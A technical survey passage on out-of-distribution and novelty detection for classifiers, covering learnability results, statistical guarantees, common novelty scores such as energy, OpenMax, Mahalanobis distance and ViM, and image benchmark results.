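Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn to detect novelty across all possible pairs of known and novel distributions. This holds for any set of candidate rules in which at least two flag different inputs. One reason is that known and novel inputs can overlap, which can make detection unlearnable even when the algorithm has only one pair of distributions to consider.

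Suppose the learner knows that it is in world A but doesn't know how common novel inputs are. Between 0.5 and 1, novel inputs are twice as dense as known ones, so the rule with the fewest errors accepts inputs in this stretch if less than a third of all inputs are novel and rejects them if more are. If 10% of all inputs are novel, accepting a fraction *q* of the stretch gives an excess risk of 0.35(1 − *q*). If 50% are novel, it gives 0.25*q*. The training data contain no information about the share of novel inputs, and no choice of *q* keeps both excess risks below about 0.146.

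The 2024 paper extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which needs no threshold and does not depend on the share of novel inputs. Suppose again that known inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and that novel inputs are uniform on either the upper half or the lower half. If we knew which half, we could build a detector with an AUROC of 0.75. But an even mixture of the two novel distributions is identical to the known distribution, so any fixed scoring method has an average AUROC of 0.5 over the two cases and must fall at least 0.25 short of 0.75 in one of them.

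Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when known and novel inputs never overlap. Their theorem applies when the rules in *H* have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. It also assumes that each input has at least one rule that would flag it, and that there is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension is enough to make learning possible in ordinary classification, but not here, because known and novel regions can interleave more finely than rules of limited flexibility can follow.

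For fully connected neural networks in this separated setting, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable, with a suitable architecture, exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels in each of three channels. A learner that accepted only the exact pictures it had already seen would eventually succeed, but it would need a number of examples comparable to the number of pictures that could occur.

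### Conditions that make detection possible

Fang and colleagues consider cases where only finitely many known distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded. They prove that novelty detection can then be learned if and only if, for each known distribution, a single rule comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible rate of both kinds of error, whichever permitted novel distribution accompanies it. The two-world example does not meet this condition because in world A, rejecting no known inputs means accepting every novel one. If the learner could rule out world A, it could accept [0, 1].

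Novelty can also be detected if known and novel inputs together fill the space fairly evenly and some available rule of limited complexity separates them without error. Any region without known data must then contain novel inputs. This is a strong assumption about photographs, since it effectively specifies where the novel inputs are.

A gap between known and novel inputs also helps. If every novel input lies more than some distance τ from every known one, and the feature space is closed and bounded, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples learns successfully. A photograph given to a handwriting classifier is an example of this far novelty. Some near novelty may overlap with known inputs, and Fang and colleagues leave open when it can be detected. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every case.

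### A weaker standard of learning

Practical detectors often do well on benchmarks, which seems to conflict with the many negative results. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, suggest that the conflict comes partly from the definition of learning. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which one sample size is enough for every world in the set. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm must still stop and reach the required accuracy in every world, but may need a thousand examples in one and a billion in another.

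Under the gap assumption, their learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts whatever falls inside. Bendale and Boult's method uses the same kind of ball, but here the assumption ensures that no novel input lies in one, so the detector never accepts a novel input. Its only errors are known inputs that fall outside every ball. More data reduce these errors, and the learner can measure how many remain on fresh known inputs and stop when there are few enough. If known inputs may be spread over an area of any size, the learner still succeeds in every case, but no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them.

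The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for known and novel regions that don't overlap.

| Further assumption | Does one sample size work for every world? | Can a learner eventually succeed in each world? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of at least τ | Only with a limit on the size of the known region | Yes |
| Known or novel density changes gradually, at a limited rate | Only with a limit on the size of the known region | Yes |
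| Known region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| Known region is convex and known inputs have a density | No, even with a limit on its size | Yes |

Under the weaker standard, detection thus becomes possible for gaps, gradual densities, and convex regions whose inputs have a density. With gradual densities, a detector can catch some novel inputs that are close to known ones. The density of known inputs must fade gradually to zero before novel territory begins, so few known inputs lie close to the border, and rejecting them causes few errors. Convexity without a density is not enough, because almost all the known inputs might lie on the circumference of a circle, with a small fraction ε inside it. The learner can safely accept only the polygon whose corners are its training examples, and that polygon never contains more than ε of the known inputs.

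The first row confirms Fang and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion and extends it to any set of rules, however flexible. To see why waiting for more data doesn't help, suppose that known inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and novel ones lie elsewhere. A successful learner must eventually stop and accept most of [0, 1]. But the same training sample could have come from known inputs that occupy a vast number of scattered points in [0, 1], with novel inputs at other points scattered among them. In that case the learner would stop just as early and accept most of the novel inputs too.

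Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction α of inputs are novel, no learner can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every separated world. If 10% of inputs are novel, this bound is 9%, while a system that accepts every input has an error rate of 10%.

Their analysis makes overlap look somewhat less hopeless. They point out that the impossibility proof for overlapping inputs relies on the learner not being given the share of novel inputs. A learner given this share and told it was in world A would have nothing left to find out. But in the two-world example, the share is fixed and learning still fails, because the location of the novel inputs remains unknown. The positive results also give a designer no way to check whether their assumptions hold. The ball method needs a value of τ in advance, which can't be determined from known data.

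### Guarantees from contaminated data

An unlabelled sample from actual use can supply some of the missing information. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, give the example of biologists surveying freshwater insects. The biologists have a collection containing only the species they want to count, plus new samples in which an unknown fraction of the insects belong to other species. They may be able to put an upper limit on that fraction.

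The method begins with any detector that gives each insect a novelty score. Let $F_0(t)$ be the fraction of clean examples that score at or below *t*, $F_m(t)$ the same fraction for the mixed sample, and α the share of novel insects in the mixture. The mixed scores are a weighted average of known and novel scores, so the novel distribution follows by subtraction:

$$F_a(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\alpha)F_0(t)}{\alpha}$$

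Suppose 10% of the mixture is novel, and that 90% of clean insects but only 81.5% of the mixed ones score at or below some *t*. Then $F_a(t)$ is (0.815 − 0.81)/0.1, or 0.05. Flagging every insect that scores above *t* would therefore catch 95% of the novel insects, along with 10% of the known ones, without anyone having to identify a novel specimen. The same approach resolves the two-world example. If 10% of inputs were novel, a mixed sample from world A would have 55% of its points in [0.5, 1] instead of 50%, and one from world B would have points between 2 and 3.

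Dividing by α magnifies any sampling error. In the insect example, an error of half a percentage point in the mixed fraction changes the estimated miss rate by five points. Liu and colleagues prove that the method misses at most a fraction *q* + ε of novel inputs, where *q* is the miss rate it aims for, with probability at least 1 − δ if the clean and mixed samples each contain

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

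examples. With *q*, ε and δ all at 0.05, the guarantee is that the method will catch 90% of novel inputs, with 95% confidence. It takes about 315,000 examples in each sample if α is 10%, and about 35 million if α is 1%.

The formula is conservative. In simulations with a target of catching 98% of novel inputs, the method caught 97.5% on average when 10% of the mixture was novel and each sample had 10,000 examples. It caught only 71% when 1% of the mixture was novel and each sample had 100 examples.

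The detection guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but a poor detector raises more false alarms. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found that the method flagged between 3.6% and 26.9% of known inputs as novel, with higher rates on images. Overestimating α preserves the detection guarantee, but overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. The later *Medix* (2025), which also filters unlabelled data collected during use, proves a limit on how many novel inputs the filter misses, but only for an idealised filter that the practical algorithm approximates.

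The guarantee also requires future novel inputs to come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. This assumption may be reasonable for insects in one river, but Liu and colleagues say it makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose inputs unlike any in the sample.

### Conformal tests control false alarms

If only known data are available, a designer can still control how often the detector flags known inputs by mistake. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse a simple way to do this. The designer sets aside *n* known examples that played no part in training and compares each new input's novelty score with theirs:

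$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of set-aside examples that score at least as high}}{n+1}$$

With 99 examples set aside, a new input gets a *p* of 0.03 if only two of them score at least as high. If the new input is known and comes from the same source as those examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Flagging inputs with *p* at or below 0.05 therefore flags such an input at most 5% of the time, whatever the detector.

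This is an average over all the sets of examples that the designer might have set aside. The actual false alarm rate varies from set to set. For nine in ten sets of 99 examples, it would be between about 2% and 9%. Bates and colleagues developed adjusted values that keep the rate within its limit for at least a chosen proportion of sets, such as 95%. The adjustment can make the detector miss more novelties.

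None of this limits how many novel inputs a test misses. In the two-world example, a test that flags 5% of known inputs can catch at most 10% of the novel inputs in world A but could catch all of them in world B, with the same false alarm guarantee in both. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that choosing a threshold to balance false alarms against misses requires examples of novel inputs, and that a poorer model of the known data tends to increase misses without affecting its false alarm guarantee.

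Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, show how the guarantee can hold while a system finds almost nothing. They study a common procedure for checking inputs in batches, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs to a chosen level *c*. It sorts the *p* values of *m* inputs, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest is at most *ck/m*, and flags the inputs with the *k* smallest values. If *m* is 1,000, *c* is 10%, and 1,000 known examples are set aside, the smallest possible *p* value is 1/1001, so the procedure cannot flag anything unless at least ten inputs have very low *p* values.

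When every novel input in a batch outscores every known example, the procedure finds all of them if there are ten, but only about 3% on average if there are five. A better detector could not raise that figure. Flagging nothing would also satisfy the guarantee. Hennhöfer and Preisach also found that detectors with the same AUROC can differ by tens of percentage points in the share of novelties they catch under this procedure, because only the highest scores count.

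### Estimating the chance of a new class

A different question is how often new classes will turn up, which a system can sometimes answer without being able to detect them. Suppose a naturalist records 1,000 animals and has seen 12 species exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next animal belongs to an unseen species at the number of species seen once divided by the number of sightings:

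$$\frac{12}{1000} = 1.2\%$$

The reasoning is that each of the 1,000 sightings was equally likely to have come last. The last animal would have been new to the naturalist if and only if its species appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of 12 of the 1,000.

For this kind of sampling, the estimate gives a value for the probability of "none of the above", which Wenmackers and Romeijn left as a symbol. It could also guide the choice of α in the insect survey, although a cautious biologist would round it up because Liu and colleagues' method needs an upper limit. With α at 1.2%, their formula requires about 24 million examples in each sample.

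The estimate assumes that past and future sightings are independent draws from the same population, so it gives little information about a different river or season. It also fails for most collections of training data, whose makers choose the classes first and then gather hundreds of examples of each. No class in such a collection appears just once, so the estimate is zero, however many other classes exist. The naturalist also had to recognise each of those 12 species as new when it appeared. If she had mistaken some for familiar species, the record would contain fewer species seen once, and her estimate of the chance of a new one would be too low.

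## How detectors compute a novelty score

Known examples alone cannot guarantee that a detector will catch novel inputs, so every practical novelty score depends on an assumption about how novel inputs differ from known ones. Most scores are post-hoc, meaning they use an already trained classifier without changing it. The classifier first turns an input into a feature vector, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that describe it. Weighted sums of these features give the logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each step discards information, so a score computed from the probabilities can miss a difference that is present in the logits or the features.

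### Probabilities and logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. The detector takes the classifier's highest probability and flags the input if it is too low. To make higher scores mean greater novelty, the formula has a minus sign:

$$s(x) = -\max_i p_i$$

This works if the classifier is less confident about novel inputs than about known ones, even if it is fairly confident about both. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Real digits usually got a higher top probability, so the AUROC was still 0.90.

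Confidence is a poorer guide to novelty when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes gives a photograph of a dog logits of 10 for each of four similar breeds and 0 for everything else. The top probability is only 0.25, although the picture plainly shows a dog. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit instead. Here it is 10, and it would still be 10 if the picture fit just one breed, whereas the top probability would rise to 0.96.

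Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits. Their score, called energy, is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

and a higher energy means a more novel input. The sum is the denominator of softmax, so the classifier has already computed it. The table compares the scores for the aeroplane from the first section, the same logits with 6 subtracted from each, and the blurred animal.

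| Logits for cat, dog and rabbit | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp (minus the energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| −1, −5, −6 | 0.976 | −1 | −0.98 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | 3 | 3.72 |

Softmax cannot distinguish the first two inputs, but their energies differ by 6. The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus the log-sum-exp, and this difference is about −0.02 in both rows. The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp both tend to be higher for known inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the signal. In an example with real pictures from Liu and colleagues, a network gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph from a known class and 0.99 to a house number, but the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

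Liu and colleagues link energy to novelty by treating $e^{-E(x)}$ as proportional to the density of the input, so that high energy means a rare input. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that the constant of proportionality is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Liu and colleagues also show that training lowers the energy attached to the correct label of each known example. However, the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so training does not fix the overall level of the logits, and the link between energy and density depends on what networks happen to learn.

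Energy is also worse at detecting ambiguity. If the blurred animal's logits were 8, 8 and 0, its log-sum-exp would be 8.69, so it would score as very familiar even though the classifier would have only an even chance of being right. *VOLTA* (2026) describes this as a common trade-off, in which many scores that beat softmax at finding novel inputs are worse at finding the classifier's mistakes on known classes.

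Some methods edit the network's internal values before computing a score such as energy. ReAct clips large features, and DICE removes the weights between features and logits that contribute least to the output. *Catalyst* (2026) also uses statistics from earlier layers, which these methods ignore.

Another approach is to replace softmax before training. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, give each class its own yes-or-no output, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which does not depend on the other classes. Logits of −1, −5 and −6 would then give about 0.27, 0.007 and 0.002, so the system could reject all three classes. Each output is trained on examples of its own class and the other known classes, so the cat output has to reject an aeroplane after training only on cats, dogs and rabbits.

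### OpenMax

OpenMax adds an "unknown" class to a classifier trained without examples of unknowns. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, based it on the pattern of logits across all classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also produces fairly high logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An artificial image built to fool the network may have a very high logit for "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern.

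The preparation takes three steps for each known class:

1. Collect the logits of all training examples that the network classified correctly, and average them to get a typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure the distance from each of those examples to the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

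The fitted function is $F(d) = 1 - e^{-(d/\lambda)^\kappa}$, where λ and κ set its scale and shape. $F(d)$ is close to 0 for ordinary distances and close to 1 for distances that would be extreme even among the outlying training examples. Bendale and Boult fit only the largest distances because the boundary between accepting and rejecting lies there.

For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the logits of the top α classes, usually ten. The class at rank *i*, at distance $d_i$ from its average pattern, gets the weight

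$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i)$$

OpenMax multiplies each logit by its weight and uses the total amount removed as the logit of the unknown class. It then applies softmax over the known classes and the unknown one. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose that typical cats have much higher logits than the aeroplane's 5, 1 and 0, so *F* is 0.99 for both cat and dog. With α set to 3, the weights are 0.34, 0.67 and 1. The logits shrink to 1.70, 0.67 and 0, and the total amount removed, 3.63, becomes the logit of the unknown class. The unknown class then has a probability of 0.82, while that of "cat" falls from 0.976 to 0.12.

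This re-weighting works as intended only when the leading logits are positive. For logits of −1, −5 and −6, the same weights would raise the cat logit to −0.34 and give the unknown class a logit of −2.31. The detector would then label the input "cat" with a probability of 0.84.

OpenMax also assumes that one average pattern represents a whole class and that unknown classes produce different patterns. Bendale and Boult expected it to miss near novelty, such as an unknown species of shark whose logits resemble those of a known one. Fitting more than 20 distances made it reject more unknown images but also more known ones.

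### Distances between features

Logits contain only the information that the classifier uses to choose among known classes. Distance-based methods use the feature vector, which can contain more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary together around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

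$$s(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here *f(x)* is the input's feature vector. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where known examples vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 1 to the score, but the same deviation in the second adds 16.

The formula treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if the features did form such clouds, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form of softmax. However, features with other distributions can also suit a softmax classifier. To support the Gaussian assumption, they also report that choosing the class with the nearest average was about as accurate as using softmax.

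Later work cast doubt on this explanation of why the method works. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, statistically tested the features of each class and found that they were not Gaussian. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that a version of the method without class information detected novelty almost as well. The score may therefore depend less on separate clouds for each class than on directions in which known inputs vary little.

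*Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before the Gaussian fit. According to *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), this makes detection more robust across network designs.

Sun and colleagues compute a score without the Gaussian assumption. Their method also scales each vector to length 1, then measures its distance to every stored training vector. The score is the distance to the *k*th nearest. They set *k* to 50 for 50,000 pictures in ten classes and to 200 for a collection with 100 classes. With *k* above 1, a single odd training example cannot make a novel input look familiar.

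The two distances can lead to opposite decisions about the same input. If the features of known cats form a ring with nothing in the middle, their mean lies at the centre, so an input there gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score. But its nearest neighbours are a full radius away, so the nearest-neighbour method can flag it as novel.

Nearest-neighbour scoring resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's method of placing balls around training examples, but lacks its guarantee. Their proof assumed a gap between known and novel inputs, whereas a network may map an aeroplane and a cat to nearly the same features, so the training method matters. Sun and colleagues got better results after contrastive training, which pulls examples of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes away. Some open-set methods also learn reference points during training. Li and colleagues object that no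 distance formula can select the most useful features in advance, because those features depend on the kind of novel input.

### Combining features and logits

In a classifier with 512 features and ten logits, the features can change in many ways without changing any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, introduced a score that accounts for such changes.

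The method first finds the directions in which the training features mostly vary. For a new input, it measures the length *r* of the part of the feature vector that these directions leave out, called the residual. It multiplies *r* by a constant α to get a "virtual" logit for novelty, then applies softmax to the virtual and real logits together. The probability of the virtual class is the score:

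$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The constant α is the average maximum logit on training examples divided by their average residual. If these are 6 and 2, α is 3. A cat with logits of 5, 1 and 0 and a residual of 1.5 has a virtual logit of 4.5 and a score of 0.37. An aeroplane with the same logits and a residual of 3 has a virtual logit of 9 and a score of 0.98. Softmax, energy and OpenMax would each give the two pictures identical results.

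The score is not a calibrated probability of novelty. Because of how the method sets α, an ordinary known input may have a virtual logit about as high as its top real one, and so a score near 0.5. Wang and colleagues show that the score ranks inputs in the same order as $\alpha r$ plus the energy. A large residual can therefore offset low energy, and vice versa.

Two methods from 2026 extend this idea. *CORE* (2026) splits the feature vector into a part that reflects the classifier's confidence and a remainder that reflects whether the input belongs to the known data. It scores each part, puts both scores on a common scale and adds them, so that either can flag an input as novel. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with measures of how fragile the classifier's decision is and how consistent its output remains when the input is transformed. It assumes that the network is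 less stable on novel inputs, even when its confidence or features look normal.

### Disagreement between networks

Several networks can learn the same training data equally well and still make different predictions on inputs unlike it. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks on the full dataset, each from a different random starting point and with the examples in a different order. They average the networks' probabilities and treat an average spread across several classes as a sign of uncertainty.

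Suppose that three of five cat-and-dog classifiers give an input a 98% chance of being a cat, and the other two give it a 98% chance of being a dog. The average for "cat" is 59.6%. An ambiguous picture could give the same average if all five networks put the chance of "cat" at 59.6%. The average alone cannot separate these cases, but entropy can. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, from 0 bits for certainty to 1 bit for even odds between two classes. It splits as follows:

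$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy} + \text{disagreement}$$

The left side is 0.97 bits for both pictures. For the first picture, the average entropy is 0.14 and disagreement accounts for the other 0.83. For the second, there is no disagreement. Researchers call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data. They call the disagreement epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Disagreement is the more plausible sign of novelty.

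A Bayesian version would weight all possible settings of the network by how well they fit the data. Doing this exactly takes too much computation, so practitioners use approximations such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times while randomly switching off some of its units. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that Bayesian averaging assumes that the true model is among those under consideration, while an ensemble can combine several wrong models into a better one. But if every network in the ensemble has only "cat" and "dog" as outputs, they may all confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat. Li and colleagues add that with unlimited known data, Bayesian uncertainty about the model would disappear, although novel inputs would still exist.

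### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training inputs and can estimate the density *p(x)* of a new one. The natural novelty score is −log *p(x)*, which assumes that novel inputs fall where known inputs are rare. This score needs no class labels, but it can be badly wrong. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs similar to the training data, apparently because the models capture low-level image statistics more than content.

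Part of the trouble is that an input can have low density without being likely to be novel. Suppose a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for known inputs and on 2 for novel inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of −3 and 3 are equally rare among known inputs, so a density score treats them alike. But a value of 3 is about 55 times as common among novel inputs as among known ones, while −3 is about 3,000 times as common among known inputs as among novel ones. Li and colleagues, who use these two curves as an example, argue that a detector needs the ratio between the two densities, which also appears in Narasimhan and colleagues' rule.

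The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) shows likelihood ratios separating known from novel inputs better than density does. The ratio's denominator comes from the model of known data, but the numerator requires a second model of novel inputs, so its designer has to decide what those inputs might look like.

High density doesn't guarantee that an input is typical either. In a standard bell-shaped distribution over 1,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, yet almost every sample lies about 32 units away. An input at the centre would get the lowest possible density-based novelty score, even though such an input would almost never occur in the known data.

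### Training for the unknown

A designer who has examples from outside the known classes can use them in training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the list of classes unchanged and teach the classifier to be uncertain about the extra examples, or outliers. With *K* known classes, the training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

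The first term is the ordinary loss for classifying a known input *x* with label *y*. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier *x′* a probability of 1/*K* for every class. If the aeroplane served as an outlier, its probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 would make the second term 3.02, compared with a minimum of 1.10. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. After training, the detector can use the maximum softmax probability as before.

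The outliers must not contain known classes, or the classifier would learn to be uncertain about those classes. They also need to be varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. A large collection of real photographs worked much better. A classifier of house numbers trained with such photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs, even though these look little like the photographs.

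Making all the probabilities equal does not guarantee high energy. Logits of 5, 5 and 5 fully satisfy the second term, but their energy is −6.10, which would make the aeroplane look more familiar than before. Liu and colleagues therefore add a different penalty when they train for an energy detector. It applies when a known input's energy is above one limit or an outlier's is below another, and it grows with the square of the distance from that limit. With a limit of −2 for outliers, the original aeroplane, at −5.02, gets a penalty of about 9.1.

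The other approach is to add a class called "other" to the classifier and label the outliers with it. The classifier can then assign probability to "other" when no known class fits, but it learns only what its examples of "other" have in common. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The examples of "other" therefore have to represent whatever the classifier will encounter in use. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for self-driving cars, which keep encountering different surprises.

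Some designers generate artificial outliers instead. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues describe methods that create images close to known examples but just outside their classes, to teach the classifier a tighter boundary. These images may help with near novelty, but Jang and Kim note that nobody knows whether they represent the unknown classes a system will encounter.

### Setting the threshold

Whatever the score, designers usually set the threshold using only known data, much as in the conformal tests. They score a set of known examples and choose the threshold that accepts a target share of them, usually 95%. With 1,000 examples, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. The examples must be separate from the training data because a network usually fits its training examples better than new ones. With nearest neighbours, each training example would even count itself as a neighbour at distance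 zero.

How often a detector's flags are correct depends on how common novel inputs are, even if it flags only about 5% of known inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel and the detector catches 60 of them, it will also flag about 495 known inputs, so only about 11% of its flags will be correct.

A detector whose threshold was set without novel data may still have used such data to tune its other settings. OpenMax has several other settings, and Bendale and Boult suggest choosing them with the help of some images from unknown classes. Lee and colleagues criticise an earlier method, ODIN, for tuning its settings on examples of novel inputs, which designers often do not have. They show that their own method can be tuned on known data alone. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that many detectors were tuned on the same type of anomaly that later appeared in their tests, which makes those tests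 easier than real use.

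## Benchmark results for image classifiers

Open-set benchmarks split one labelled collection into known and unknown classes. A standard test uses TinyImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. Researchers train a classifier on 20 classes, add pictures from the other 180 at test time, and measure how well the novelty score separates pictures of known classes from pictures of unknown ones. They repeat this with five different choices of the 20 classes and average the results.

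OOD benchmarks take their novel pictures from other datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised this kind of test. Its largest benchmark uses ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and takes novel pictures from five other datasets. Three count as far novelty: one of plants, one of textures, and the varied OpenImage-O. The other two, SSB-hard and NINCO, count as near novelty. The 1,000 known classes are too diverse to judge nearness by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues put the datasets on which existing detectors scored worst in the near group. Low scores for near novelty on this benchmark are therefore partly a result of how that group was chosen.

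A good score shows that a detector can separate a benchmark's known images from its novel ones. It doesn't show what share of novel images the detector would catch in use, because the testers chose the novel images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) points out that nobody can draw a random sample of the concepts that might turn up. The choice of unknown classes makes a large difference to the score. In tests of ImageNet classifiers in *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.06 when the unknown classes were closer in meaning to the known ones, but by only about 0.006 when the number of randomly chosen unknown classes rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

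### Accuracy and novelty detection

By 2021, many open-set methods had reported large gains over the maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues suspected that much of the gain came from better-trained classifiers. They trained a small network with three methods on handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs, and compared its accuracy on the known classes with its AUROC. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Among larger networks of various designs trained on ImageNet-1K, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both groups of unknown classes.

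They then improved the baseline just by training the classifier better, with more epochs, more varied distortions of the training pictures and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, the AUROC of the softmax score rose from 0.577 to 0.827, and the maximum logit reached 0.830. The same training raised ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method, from 0.782 to 0.825. With this training, ARPL+CS and the maximum logit had almost identical averages across six tests.

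Vaze and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence better matches how often they are right, which makes low confidence a better sign of novelty. This tendency does not always hold. Zhang and colleagues found that two transformers, a newer type of network, detected novelty no better than a ResNet-50 despite being about five percentage points more accurate. They suspect that the detectors, most of which were designed for older networks, do not suit transformers.

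### Scores for near and far novelty

The table gives AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues for detectors that work on an already trained classifier. ASH, like ReAct, edits the network's features before computing energy. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Novelty score | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
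| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| OpenMax | 0.748 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 | 0.785 |

On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats softmax by 0.105 on far novelty but only 0.022 on near novelty. On CIFAR-10, ASH comes last. The best near-novelty score on ImageNet-1K, 0.822, came from combining ASH with AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of distorted pictures. The same AugMix network scored 0.775 with softmax.

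For the far ImageNet-1K tests with the same type of network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an FPR@95 of 51% for softmax, 38% for energy and 34% for OpenMax. The gap between near and far novelty persists in newer work. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on both images and text. The model's AUROC is 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, where it accepts 61% of the novel pictures.

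Zhang and colleagues also added blurred, stylised and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the ImageNet-1K test. A good detector should accept these as known classes. With them included, the near AUROC of most methods fell by more than 0.10, and that of softmax fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

### Known objects in the novel test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets most commonly used as novel data for ImageNet-1K and found that many showed objects from ImageNet-1K classes.

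| Test set | Pictures that show a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

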